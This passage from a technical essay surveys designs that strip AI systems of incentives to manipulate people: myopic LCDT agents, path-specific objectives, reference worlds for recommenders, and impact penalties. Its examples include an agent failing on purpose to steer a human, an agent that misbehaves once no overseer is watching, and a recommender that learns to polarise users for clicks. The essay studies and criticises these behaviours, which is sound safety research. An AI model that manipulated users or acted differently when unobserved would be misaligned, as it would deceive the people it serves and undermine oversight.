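where the sum runs over its possible actions and p(a') is the probability it assigned in advance to taking each one. The other agent's behaviour then has the same distribution whatever the LCDT agent does. The cuts apply only when it makes a decision, so it can still learn an accurate model in which its actions do affect people.

Shimi and Hubinger illustrate the benefit with a game of imitation. In each round, a human picks one of two actions and an agent tries to match it. If the agent fails in all the early rounds, the human copies the agent's action in the last round. Otherwise, the human chooses at random. Suppose a match earns 1 point in each of three early rounds and 10 points in the last. Playing honestly earns 8 points on average, 3 from the early rounds and 5 from the last. Failing on purpose earns 10, so a CDT agent does that. An LCDT agent treats the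 human's last action as beyond its influence, so it expects to lose 3 points and gain nothing by failing, and it plays honestly.

In another of their decision problems, an agent can't tell whether an overseer is watching. Misbehaving in front of the overseer earns 1 point and ends the game, while misbehaving later, with no overseer, earns 4. A CDT agent has some reason to cooperate and wait. An LCDT agent sees no way to influence the overseer, so it gains nothing by cooperating and misbehaves at the first opportunity. Shimi and Hubinger count this as a success, because people can catch the misbehaviour in training and correct it.

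LCDT greatly limits what an agent can do. Shimi and Hubinger acknowledge that an LCDT agent can't even ask someone to open a door, since it expects the request to have no effect. In a comment on *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Holtman adds that if a person supplies the agent's reward, every action looks equally good to the agent. An LCDT recommender would likewise give cats and pandas the same score, because a click is the user's decision. If the reward comes from a sensor instead, Holtman expects LCDT to perform well and to suppress the agent's incentive to deceive bystanders into helping it.

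The agent also plans ahead less well, because its later decisions are among those it can't influence. It may still begin a long project if it already expects to continue it later. Shimi and Hubinger give the example of starting a paperclip factory, and suggest that ruling out such plans would require limits on what the agent expects itself to do.

LCDT can also make an agent wrong about the world. One commenter imagines an LCDT agent deciding whether to burn a kite that someone is flying. The agent initially thought it had a 10% chance of burning the kite, so it assumes a 90% chance that the person will have a kite to steer. After the kite has burned, the agent's model still contains a person who is probably flying it. Holtman pictures this person miming, perhaps holding a string with nothing on the end. A causal model will always produce some score for an action, but the score may be strange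 and the resulting behaviour inappropriate or dangerous.

A second objection in the comments is that the agent can leave someone's choice alone and change its consequences. If a person is about to press button A, the agent can rewire the buttons so that A does what B used to do, because LCDT cuts the arrow to the person's choice but not the arrow to the buttons. A third objection is that an agent might delete itself to free up disk space, since it assumes that its later behaviour will be the same regardless. Defenders of LCDT replied that an agent with no belief in its influence on people has no reason to hide such behaviour, so it would show up in training. They said that the theory is meant to make an agent non-deceptive, not to give it good aims. Someone would still have to find an LCDT agent that behaves acceptably. One critic doubted that this would be easy, because the agent will accept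 any amount of harm that comes about through other agents for a tiny gain elsewhere.

Shimi and Hubinger therefore see LCDT mainly as a way to build simulators. An agent whose task is to output what another system would output can do so without influencing anyone, and it gains nothing from making that system easier to predict. The critic still worried that an accurate simulation of people may contain agents, which the LCDT agent would believe it could not influence.

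### Working out which parts are agents

LCDT needs a causal model with the agents already marked. If the model represents a person as a collection of physical parts, none of which counts as an agent, LCDT cuts no causal links to that person, and the agent using LCDT is free to deceive them. Shimi and Hubinger hope that some models will mark agents without help. Large language models might, because they have to reproduce many texts that use the concept of agency.

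Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change how it chooses if its actions began to have different effects, which can be tested by experiment. In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The squares are icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gets the cheese 70% of the time and going left 30%. If someone moves the cheese so that it is on the right with probability 0.1, these figures swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn will start going left. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay where it was if the pipe were wider.

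To apply the test to a whole system, the analyst adds a second node for each variable. This node, called the variable's mechanism, represents the rule that determines the variable, such as how the mouse chooses or the probability that the cheese is on the right. The procedure then has three stages.

1. The analyst holds everything fixed except two nodes, varies one of them, and draws an arrow if the other responds. Repeating this for every pair gives the full graph.
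2. For each arrow from the mechanism of a variable W to the mechanism of a variable V, the analyst makes two checks. If V's mechanism still responds after W has lost its effects on everything else, W matters for its own sake. If V's mechanism stops responding once V has lost its own effects, V was responding for the sake of its consequences.
3. When both checks succeed, the analyst labels V a decision and W a utility. Decisions and utilities that are connected in this way belong to the same agent.

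For the mouse, the checks identify its choice as the decision and getting the cheese as the utility, while its position is neither. If getting the cheese no longer depended on the mouse's position, the mouse would stop adapting to the ice.

People pass this test easily because they usually change their behaviour when they learn that its consequences have changed. A thermostat fails it, because it would go on switching the heater as before even if someone converted the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Similarly, a reinforcement learning system counts as an agent while it trains, but its learned policy generally does not once its designers freeze it. An LCDT agent that relied on this test might therefore be willing to mislead another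 AI system that had finished training, unless the LCDT agent's designer included the other system's training process in the model.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the right decisions and utilities if, among other assumptions, the agents respond optimally to every change and the analyst can alter every mechanism in a way the agents can learn about. That is realistic in a software simulation but much less so with people. The result also depends on which variables the analyst includes. If the analyst leaves out a decision, the procedure may label that decision's effects as decisions.

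They describe two failures. When a human and a robot share one utility, the procedure assigns all their decisions to a single agent. LCDT would still work in this case, because it cuts the agent's influence on its own later decisions as well as on other agents' decisions. The second failure would matter more. Suppose Ann's choice affects only Bob's utility, and Bob's choice affects Ann's utility. Ann may have good reason to consider how Bob will react to her policy, but no path leads from her choice to her own utility, so the procedure treats her choice as a chance event. An LCDT agent would then include its influence on her choice when scoring its actions.

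### What each construction requires and gives up

| Construction | What the designer must know | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual objective | How people with their original opinions would respond to each post | Clicks that depend on changed opinions |
| Path-specific objective | The causal graph, which states are delicate, and how those states would develop under a default | Any reward that depends on its own influence on the delicate states |
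| LCDT | The causal graph, which nodes are agents' decisions, and how likely the agent was to take each action | Any reward that depends on its influence on other agents or on its own later decisions |

The counterfactual objective requires the least of its designer, who needs one good predictor but no model of how opinions form. In the panda example, however, it yields 0.97 clicks instead of 2.0.

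A path-specific objective can protect any state over many steps. But the designer has to draw the graph, observe states such as beliefs at least in part, and make what Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision about what is delicate. Performance losses vary widely. The ice-cream agent's return fell from 10 to 1, while the simulated recommenders lost almost nothing, because most of their accuracy came from learning what users liked.

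LCDT treats influence on all agents alike, so the designer doesn't have to make the ethical decision. But this means it also blocks requests, advice and answers, which are the purpose of most assistants. LCDT removes more influences than the narrower methods do, yet it doesn't protect everything they can. It removes only influence on decisions, and the position of the person on the path is a physical fact. An LCDT agent that expected its later self to try the short way would still push the person into the river.

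### Language models

A limited search found no applications of path-specific objectives to language models in 2025 and 2026. The studies it did find mostly measure manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), for example, reports experiments in which people in the US, the UK and India interacted with a model about public policy, finance or health. It measures how often the model used manipulative techniques and how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed. The study does not modify the model's objective, but measurements like these could help show whether such a modification had worked.

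Applying the method to a chatbot would mean simulating how a conversation would go if the user's beliefs developed as they would have under some default reply. Describing the desired incentives in the prompt would be far easier, but some evidence suggests that this is unreliable. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) tested models on six tasks and found that restating an objective in the prompt, or attaching a multiplier to it, barely changed their behaviour. Incentives built into the structure of the task, as in the bargaining and committee tasks, had a clear effect. Telling a model that it earns nothing from changes in its user's opinions may have as little effect as the prompt changes did, although the study did not test that instruction.

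## Which world counts as the ordinary one

A designer who wants a recommender to ignore its influence on a user's opinions must also specify which opinions it should assume when predicting the user's clicks. The choice made little difference in Farquhar and colleagues' simulated recommender, but the simulated users' tastes changed only by growing stronger for whatever they saw. Real people also change their minds for reasons unrelated to the feed, and sometimes because a post taught them something. Their opinions are connected to their knowledge and skills, so a designer who replaces the opinions has to decide what to do about those.

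### Four replacement values

The simplest replacement is a past value, such as the opinions the user held when she joined. A second option is to forecast how her current opinions would develop if the system now took some default action. A third, the default policy, uses the opinions she would have if a plain system, such as a random feed, had served her since she joined. A fourth, natural drift, uses the opinions she would have with no system at all.

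Two invented users show how these differ. A gardener clicks on political posts with probability 0.2 and on gardening posts with probability 0.5. An election is coming, and in three weeks she will click on political posts with probability 0.7 whatever the recommender shows her. Another user believes in a herbal cold remedy and clicks on posts about it with probability 0.6. The recommender shows him an accurate article about a trial in which the remedy had no effect. He believes the article and from then on clicks on remedy posts with probability 0.1.

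| Replacement value | Gardener's interest in politics in week three (really 0.7) | Remedy user's interest in the remedy after the article (really 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the outset | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Value under a default action, starting from today | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Value under a default policy since the outset | 0.7 | 0.6, unless the default system would have shown him the article |
| Natural drift | 0.7 | 0.6, unless he would have heard of the trial elsewhere |

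If the initial value defines the ordinary world, the recommender keeps offering gardening posts to someone who now wants political news. Using the default action serves both users best, because each forecast starts from the person as they are now. But the forecast would also start from the remedy user's current beliefs if the article had been false and had persuaded him that the remedy also cures flu. Any effect the system had on him before today, deliberate or not, is included in the starting point. Using a default policy or natural drift leaves out this past influence, but for the same reason it also leaves out what he has learned from the system.

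None of the four gives the recommender a reason to show him the article. Suppose that, once disillusioned, he would read so many posts about medical research that the site gained clicks overall. An ordinary recommender would then have an incentive to disillusion him. In the reference world, his belief is the same whether or not he reads the article, so the recommender gets credit only for the click on the article itself. The same calculation removes the incentive to change his beliefs with a false article. A designer who wants the system to inform people has to reward that separately or leave factual beliefs out of the protected state.

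### A recommender that polarises its users

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) uses a reference world to diagnose a recommender, not to train it. "User tampering" means manipulating users' opinions through recommendations to increase long-term engagement. A recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from what the same training would have taught it to recommend in a world where recommendations did not affect later preferences. Taken literally, this standard is so strict that a recommender could fail it because of the small variations in behaviour that appeared when training was repeated in the paper's own experiment.

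In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender makes 30 political recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. Each user has a separate probability of clicking for each source. A "strong left" user starts at 0.4 for the left-wing source and 0.1 for each of the others. When a partisan user sees an article from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a maximum probability of 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research which found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. The recommender observes only its own recommendations and the clicks.

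They trained the recommender by Q-learning on five users, from strong left to strong right, and then ran 10,000 test episodes with each. With left-wing users, it spent about the first quarter of an episode showing centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's leanings. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked on. For the rest of the episode it showed mostly left-wing articles, which the users had become more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it applied the same strategy to users it had not been trained on. It could not polarise the centrist user, and it kept close to that user's original preferences.

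The middle phase makes this better evidence of a learned incentive than a change in opinions alone would be. Articles that a user dislikes bring few clicks, so the recommender benefits from showing them only if they help later articles get more clicks. The experiment doesn't show that any real platform does this, since the designers built in the opportunity for the recommender to find.

The strategy also gained very little over a crude alternative, which recommended at random for the first third of the episode and then kept to the most successful source. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training settled on tampering every time even though harmless policies did about as well. The small gain also suggests that removing the incentive would reduce clicks only slightly here. A recommender that knew the strong left user's original tastes and showed only left-wing articles would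 get an expected 0.4 × 30 = 12 clicks without polarising the user.

Everitt and colleagues' remedy, scoring recommendations with a separate model of the user's preferences, would therefore have worked in this simulation. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that it would fail someone like the gardener. If a user becomes interested in politics on her own, a system that relies on an outdated model of her preferences will keep showing her very little of it. The simulated users never change on their own, so this problem does not arise in the simulation.

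Kasirzadeh and Evans also explain why several other remedies designed to stop agents from tampering with their reward functions do not carry over to recommender systems. Those remedies assume that the hidden quantity an agent might tamper with does not affect what happens next in its environment. A user's preferences do affect this, because they determine what she clicks on, and the recommender needs those clicks to learn anything. They conclude that designers need to better understand how preferences change naturally.

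### Estimating natural change

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues try to estimate that change from ordinary records of what users saw and chose. Ideally, they would know how someone's preferences would develop if she could see and take in all content. Nobody has data on such a person, so they substitute a recommender that picks posts at random and call the resulting changes "natural preference shifts". In the terms used above, the random feed is a default policy, not natural drift, because it can also change people.

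Their method has three parts.

1. A neural network reads a user's history and estimates her next preferences. A model of how people choose turns the estimate into a predicted choice, and the training program compares this with what she actually chose.
2. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the program lets it recommend something to a simulated user, draws a choice from the network's prediction, adds the choice to the history and repeats.
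3. Existing users may already have changed under an earlier system. For them, another network works backwards from later behaviour to the preferences they started with, and the simulation begins again from there under a different recommender.

Carroll and colleagues then use the estimates in training. They represent an item and a user's preferences as vectors, x and u, and measure engagement by the product uᵀx, which is high when the two match. The recommender's score for each item is the sum of three such products, one each for the user's current preferences, her initial preferences and her preferences under the random feed.

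This is closer to an impact penalty than to an incentive-following design. The first product still rewards the recommender for making current preferences easier to satisfy. The other two also leave room for influence, because the user picks the item according to her real preferences, and the recommender can raise these products by keeping those preferences close to the replacement values. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that relying on initial preferences alone would make a system actively try to stop people from changing.

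In the experiment, preferences were directions on a circle. All users started near 130 degrees, but they chose less randomly when their preferences were around 80 or 270 degrees, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting their preferences to either of those directions. Carroll and colleagues compared recommenders that consider only the next step with recommenders that plan over many steps. The table gives total engagement as judged by each set of preferences, for recommenders trained on the true simulated users.

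| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, ordinary score | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Many steps, ordinary score | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One step, combined score | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Many steps, combined score | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-term recommender got the most engagement, but its recommendations were worthless by people's original standards. Using the combined score made the content suit all three sets of preferences but reduced current engagement by about 30%.

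No real designer has the true users to train on. When the long-term recommender trained on the learned model of users instead, the combined score worked almost as well, with 5.48, 5.61 and 4.43 in the three columns. The learned model was less reliable for evaluating recommenders. It greatly overestimated the harmful recommender that had trained on it with the ordinary score, putting engagement under random-feed preferences at 1.48 when the true figure was −1.83. It still ranked that recommender below the one trained with the combined score. Carroll and colleagues warn that their counterfactual estimates can be less accurate when a new recommender leads users into situations very unlike those in the records.

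The method also requires knowing in advance how preferences lead to choices, because different preferences can produce the same clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe two students who click on the same three articles about university politics, one out of interest in politics and the other because friends appear in the photographs. A system cannot tell the students apart from their clicks alone, although their later interests will probably differ.

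Any estimate of natural drift also depends on a theory of how people change. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Recommendation Systems*, assume that everyone has an innate opinion x₀ to which they tend to return. If someone with current opinion x clicks on content that expresses opinion u, their next opinion is

αx₀ + βx + (1 − α − β)u,

where α and β are fixed weights. If they don't click, u drops out and the other two weights grow in proportion until they add up to one. With α and β both at 0.4, a person whose innate opinion is 0 and who clicks every time on content at 1 will settle at 1/3. If they then stop clicking, their opinion falls to 1/6, then 1/12, and so on towards 0.

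In this model, natural drift eventually leads to the innate opinion, so a designer could use either as the replacement value. But the innate opinion never changes, so the model cannot represent a gardener who takes up politics permanently. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh use the model to study what users can do for themselves, and prove that people who click less whenever their opinion has moved too far drift less, on average, than people who click at a constant rate. A system that learns preferences from clicks could mistake this caution for a loss of interest.

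### Whose preferences should count

Even with perfect forecasts, a designer would still have to choose which preferences to use. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, assume that the designer knows exactly how a person's preferences change, and compare eight ways of scoring a system. In one of their examples, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. In his natural state, Bob rates a conspiracy post at −100 and being left alone at 10. A single post turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates another post at 100 and being left alone at −100. Whenever the system leaves him alone, he returns to his natural state.

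A system that scores each step by Bob's preferences at that moment gets a higher score by converting him. Over three steps, showing him a post every time scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while leaving him alone scores 30. If the system instead uses his initial preferences, or those he would have had without the system, it leaves him alone.

The results are different if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system arrives. A system scored by his initial preferences will show him conspiracy posts forever, which Carroll and colleagues call lock-in. One scored by his natural drift will show him one post and then stop, because without the system he would have lost interest after one step.

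But suppose the system makes a new forecast at every step, starting from Bob's current state. Each post it shows him keeps him a conspiracy theorist, so the next forecast also starts from a conspiracy theorist, and the system shows him another post. Bob never recovers, although every forecast predicts that he would if the system left him alone. The default action, which worked best for the gardener and the remedy user, is therefore the wrong choice for Bob. Carroll and colleagues raise a similar concern about retraining a system on someone's latest preferences, since a person who is already locked in may ask to stay that way.

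A replacement value can also lead the system to change the preferences it replaces. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. By his initial preferences, his AI assistant should encourage him to write and keep encouraging him after he has come to hate it. Natural drift, which uses the preferences he would have had without the assistant, gives the same result because he would have kept his ambition. The assistant gains nothing from the change in his preferences, which is a side effect of giving him what he originally wanted.

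Carroll and colleagues argue that no general formula reliably chooses the right preferences. They describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. She dislikes being nudged when she is tired, but after exercising she is glad of the nudge and wants the trainer to nudge her in future, even when she is tired. Her case has exactly the same states, actions and ratings as Bob's. Someone who thinks the system should respect Bob's natural preferences may well think the trainer should follow the preferences Diana has after exercising. If both judgements are right, any rule based only on the states, actions and ratings gets one of the cases wrong.

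The remedy user raises the same problem, since a true article and a false one can change his clicks in the same way. Carroll and colleagues mention a partial solution for factual beliefs in an appendix, where the designer could score posts by how the user would rate them if he had correct beliefs. The system then gains nothing by deceiving him, and it no longer has to treat his old mistake as the standard. But someone has to decide which beliefs are correct, which is far easier for a drug trial than for politics.

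Two of the eight objectives avoid choosing between a person's different selves by restricting the system more tightly. One allows the system to maximise current satisfaction only if the person's preferences develop exactly as they would have without it. The other permits a plan only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. For both Bob and Diana, these objectives lead the system to do nothing, and a tutor or therapy chatbot that never influenced anyone would be of little use.

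Carroll and colleagues present their tiny examples as proof that each objective can fail. The examples don't show how often each would fail with real people. The choice may be fairly easy for a designer working in one narrow area where everyone agrees which changes are harmful.

### What else stays equal

Choosing a replacement value settles what happens to the protected variable, but Armstrong and Gorman's objection concerns all the other variables. Their example, based on a tactic from a US patent, is a mobile game in which a system picks a new player's opponent to get her to buy weapons. The example has two versions, and in both the system scores each match by what she would buy if she kept her original ranking of the weapons.

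In the version where this works, the shop sells a longsword for 5 coins and a flashier sword, the Flaming Poisoning Raging Sword of Doom, for 20. The newcomer knows that the two are equally good in play. She then loses to a strong player and learns that swords are useful, whichever sword the player used. If the player used a longsword, she still ranks the two equally and buys the cheaper one. If the player used the flashy sword, she blames her defeat on not having it and buys it.

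The system would ordinarily choose the opponent with the flashy sword. When it uses her original ranking, it predicts a sale of 5 coins after either match, because she has learned the same thing about swords in both. It then has no reason to prefer the manipulative match, though it is still free to choose it.

Armstrong and Gorman then replace the flashy sword with a flashy mace that is also as good as the longsword. Players handle a mace differently from a sword, so a newcomer who watches an expert use a mace starts to learn how to fight with it. Her opponent's weapon now determines both her skill and her ranking.

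| Opponent's weapon | Skill she picks up | Her ranking afterwards | What she spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Sword | Both equal | 5 coins |
| Mace | Mace | Mace better | 20 coins |
| Mace | Mace | Both equal | Never observed |

The system needs the last row to score the match against the mace. It has to predict what a player would buy if she had learned to use a mace but still thought the weapons equal. There are never any such players among those it matches, however many it matches, so their average spending would be zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

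The system therefore has to extrapolate from the first two rows, and more than one rule fits them. If it has learned that players buy the weapon they rank highest, it predicts 5 coins for the missing case, since the longsword is cheaper, and the construction works as before. If it has learned that players buy the weapon they know how to use, it predicts 20 coins. This rule doesn't use rankings, so the original ranking makes no difference and the system goes on matching newcomers against players with maces. Armstrong and Gorman say that skill has become a proxy for the ranking, and that this will tend to happen whenever the two carry information about each other.

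More data may bring in a few players who fit the last row, but they will be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who never notices how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace because she likes how it looks. Suppose 10,000 newcomers lose to a mace, and only 10 of them keep their original ranking. If 8 of these 10 buy the mace for its looks and the other 2 buy the longsword, the system predicts average spending of 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 5 = 17 coins. That is more than the 5 coins it predicts for a longsword match, so these 8 players' choices lead it to give everyone an opponent with a mace. With different unusual players in the sample, it might do something quite different, so its behaviour is hard to predict.

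The same difficulty can affect recommenders. A series of posts about a political movement may change a reader's sympathies and teach her the movement's vocabulary and its leaders' names. A system made to assume her original sympathies could still use her new knowledge to predict her clicks. The experiments by Farquhar and colleagues do not test for this, because their program could set simulated preferences to any value and run the simulation.

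### How far the replies reach

In the reply that announced the term "instrumental control incentive", Everitt agreed that side effects on a variable are especially likely when the variable is statistically dependent on the agent's utility. Armstrong answered that the danger is greater than a side effect, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable. Everitt accepted that there might be subtleties here.

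The new term clarifies what the formal result covers but does not solve the problem with the mace. The diagram test concerns the functions in the model, and in a correct model of the reference world the ranking has no path to the score. But the agent plans with functions it has learned from data. If it has learned that purchases depend on skill when they actually depend on the ranking, this error will lead it to choose the manipulative match, and the diagram will not show the error.

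Holtman found it unclear whether the example's problem is supposed to be the pursuit of purchases or the manipulation of rankings. If players buy maces because they have learned to use them, the system is making money by teaching a skill, which the designers never asked it to stop doing. The construction has failed only if purchases depend on the ranking.

He then added two arrows to the causal graph. One makes explicit that the player's knowledge of the game affects her ranking. The other runs directly from the choice of opponent to purchases, because an opponent could also affect spending in other ways, for example by stealing everything the newcomer owns and forcing her to replace it. In the new graph, the designer can replace both the player's knowledge and her ranking with their original values. Holtman claimed that this partly solves the problem of improbable worlds.

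Replacing her knowledge and ranking does deal with the rule that players buy what they know how to use, since the system can no longer count her new skill with the mace. But the data also fit a third rule, that players buy whatever weapon their opponent carried. A system can learn this rule through the arrow from the opponent to purchases, which the replacement doesn't affect. The designer could cut that arrow too, but then the choice of opponent would no longer affect the score. In that case, Holtman himself suggested picking opponents at random.

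Data in which the ranking and the skill vary separately would help more. After newcomers lose to a mace, the game could give a random selection of them accurate statistics showing that the two weapons win equally often. Those who believed the figures would have learned to use a mace while still ranking the weapons equally, which is the missing row of the table. There would be many such players, most of them ordinary. The statistics might affect purchases in other ways, but the designer could measure some of this by also showing them to players who had faced a longsword. Restoring a reader's original political sympathies while leaving her with everything the posts had taught her seems much harder.

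As an alternative, Armstrong and Gorman propose replacing only variables that have no connection with anything the agent can do. In Armstrong's earlier work on indifference, the agent plans as though a random future event will turn out in a particular way. Since the event is independent of the agent's present choices, no skill or other by-product of those choices can serve as a proxy for it. This avoids the problem entirely for such variables, but it doesn't cover a user's opinions, which a designer protects because the recommender's choices do affect them.

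## Side effects that remain when the incentive is gone

Even if a designer solves the problems of replacement values and proxies, so that a recommender gains nothing from changing its user's opinions, the recommender may still change them as a side effect, because it has no incentive to preserve them either. Farquhar and colleagues therefore need to assume stability, meaning that influence not aimed at a delicate state will rarely harm it.

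### Two equally good posts

Suppose a recommender can show a user one of two posts, and she would click on either with probability 0.50. Reading the first doesn't change her opinion, and reading the second shifts it by 0.3 on some scale. The posts have the same score in the reference world, so the recommender's choice depends on how it breaks ties. If it tosses a coin, her opinion shifts by 0.15 on average each time she reads a post. If it always picks the last post on its list, the shift may be 0.3 every time.

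*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes a small grid world in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent can reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. An ordinary agent sometimes interfered even though it gained nothing by doing so, scoring 0.8 on a scale where 1 means leaving the sushi alone and 0 means taking it away.

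A penalty breaks the tie. If the designer subtracts w times the shift in opinion, the second post scores 0.50 − 0.3w, which is below 0.50 for any positive w. Now suppose the second post is slightly more appealing and gets a click with probability 0.55. Without a penalty, the recommender shows it every time, still with nothing to gain from the change of opinion. With the penalty, it prefers the first post only if

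0.55 − 0.3w < 0.50, or w > 0.05/0.3 ≈ 0.17.

Overman and Bayati (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. For each alternative to a designated safe action, they divide the gain in utility by the size of the change that the penalty measures. Once the penalty's weight reaches the largest of these ratios, the agent always takes the safe action.

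A designer may not want a weight that high. A third post with a click probability of 0.60 and a shift of only 0.02 has a ratio of 5. At a weight of 0.2, the recommender would rule out the second post and show the third, which seems reasonable. But it would also show a post with a click probability of 0.90 that shifts opinion by 0.3, as much as the second post does, because a high enough click probability outweighs the penalty.

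### When undirected influence does harm

Farquhar and colleagues' puzzle box stays shut under random fumbling because few combinations of pressure open it. But if its hidden catch were on the side that strikes the nail, a carpenter using the box as a mallet would open it every time, even without meaning to. Similarly, a recommender searches thousands of posts for the most appealing rather than choosing at random, so its side effects depend on whether those posts also shift opinions.

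Farquhar and colleagues recognise this danger. They suggest that the content a user finds most interesting, given her present view of the world, might also radicalise her. They call such effects "incentivized side-effects" and leave them for future work. The post with a click probability of 0.55 is a small example, because its advantage of 0.05 is enough to turn an occasional shift in opinion into a constant one.

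Nothing that can be manipulated is stable under every possible behaviour. An agent with no interest in a person's opinions could happen to take the same actions as a manipulator and do the same harm. Stability is therefore a matter of degree, and designers have to establish it by observation. One example of ordinary behaviour with bad results shows that a system is unstable, but no number of harmless examples proves that it is stable.

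Farquhar and colleagues think political beliefs may be relatively stable, because most people can think critically and are influenced from many directions. The feed experiment on X found a shift in political opinions, but the earlier studies on Meta's platforms did not. The argument is weaker if one system chooses most of what a person reads. Stability seems a safer assumption for parts of a system that designers can isolate, such as the code that computes a reward.

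Stability fails completely if every available post shifts opinions. Suppose a recommender must choose one of these three:

| Post | Click probability | Shift in opinion |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.52 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.54 | 0.6 |

A recommender with no incentive to change opinions still shows C, the most popular post, which also shifts opinion the most. If the designer penalizes opinion shifts with a weight above 0.1, the recommender shows A instead. No weight can reduce the shift below 0.1. If all three posts shifted opinion equally, the penalty would lower their scores by the same amount and the recommender would still show C. To reduce the shift further, the designer would have to find other posts or let the recommender show none.

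### Penalising impact

Impact penalties are meant to discourage harmful changes without requiring anyone to list them. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, consider very powerful systems, for which even a modest goal could be dangerous. An AI told to filter spam might shut down the internet. They give the AI the utility function

U = u − μR,

where u is its success at the task, R is its impact on the world and μ is the weight of the penalty.

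To measure the AI's impact, R, the designers compare the world in which the AI is switched on with the world in which it stays off. In one version, they choose millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. R is the most that switching on the AI changes the probability of any combination of their values. Unpredictable consequences hardly count. If the AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter and so decides a very close election, its impact is still low, because nobody could have predicted the effect.

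Armstrong and Levinstein warn that there may be no safe setting of μ between those that make the AI do nothing and those that make it do something dangerous. An obvious way to set μ, starting so high that the AI does nothing and lowering it until the AI does something useful, could therefore fail. Suppose a modest plan has u = 0.5 and impact R = 10, while a drastic plan has u = 1 and R = 12. At μ = 0.1, both plans score below zero and the AI does nothing. At μ = 0.08, the modest plan scores −0.3 and the drastic plan 0.04, so the AI goes straight from inaction to the drastic plan. If the modest plan had an impact of only 2, the AI would choose it at any μ between 0.05 and 0.25.

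Even a modest plan may have a large R, because people might notice that the AI had done something, and the news could affect economic policy and the future development of AI. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest several ways to get useful work from a low-impact AI, one of which uses a reference world. To deflect an asteroid with a laser, two AIs each calculate one coordinate, and each plans as though the other were switched off. Each AI expects the laser to miss without the other coordinate, so it can supply the correct value without expecting much impact. Because both coordinates are correct, the laser hits the asteroid. The method fails if the AIs can see each other, since they would then have to explain away what they observe.

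Krakovna and colleagues developed a penalty for agents that learn by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives its task reward minus a weight times the deviation of the current state from a baseline state. With a suitable weight, the agent will break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward is large, but it won't break a vase to save a few steps.

One simple choice for d is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state. But once the agent has broken one vase, it can never get back, so breaking a hundred more adds nothing to the penalty. Relative reachability avoids this by considering every state the agent might have reached:

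d(s, s′) = (1/N) Σ max(reach(s′, x) − reach(s, x), 0).

Here s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state, and the sum runs over all N possible states x. The function reach(s, x) ranges from 0 to 1, and is 0 when the agent can't get from s to x. The penalty is the average loss of access to other states. If the agent could have reached all ten states of a small world but can now reach only eight, d is 0.2. If further damage leaves only five within reach, d rises to 0.5.

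*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes a related penalty called attainable utility preservation. The designer supplies some auxiliary goals, and the penalty measures how much an action raises or lowers the agent's ability to achieve each of them, compared with doing nothing. In the paper's grid worlds, as few as five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent side effects. The paper attributes this to overlap between goals. For example, spilled paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will often preserve what its designers care about.

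### The baseline for a penalty

Each of these penalties needs a baseline, and the options resemble the replacement values for a reference world. A poor replacement value makes the agent misjudge what the user wants, whereas a poor baseline can give it a new reason to interfere with her.

| Baseline | State used for comparison | Behaviour it can encourage |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | Preventing changes that other people or natural processes cause |
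| Inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had never acted | Undoing its own useful work |
| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Causing delayed harm, or harm that would also follow from doing nothing |

In the sushi world, the starting state includes an uneaten dish. Once the customer eats it, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains the dish, so a penalty based on the starting state gives the agent a reason to take the food away. With this baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both reduced the agent's score from 0.8 to 0. A recommender might interfere with the gardener from the earlier example for the same reason. An election raises her interest in politics from 0.2 to 0.7, and the recommender incurs a penalty of 0.5w at every step unless it can keep her away from the news.

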